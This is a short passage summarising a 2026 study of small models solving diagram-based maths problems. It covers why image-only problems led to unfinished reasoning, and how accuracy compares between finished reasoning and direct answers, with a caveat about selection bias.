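*You Only Think Once* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference, based on tests of smaller models on mathematics problems with diagrams. When a problem appeared only as an image, the models more often failed to finish their reasoning. In the unfinished responses, they repeatedly rechecked unclear details such as crowded labels or small right-angle marks, but rechecking did not help them see these details better. Extra tokens let a model build on what it has written, but they do not correct a label it has misread.

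Every model tested was more accurate when its reasoning reached an answer than when it answered directly. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models, with four billion parameters, was right in 76.3% of the responses that reached an answer. Part of the advantage over direct answers may come from selection, since a model is more likely to finish on problems it finds easy. A fair comparison would use direct answers to only the problems on which the model finished reasoning.
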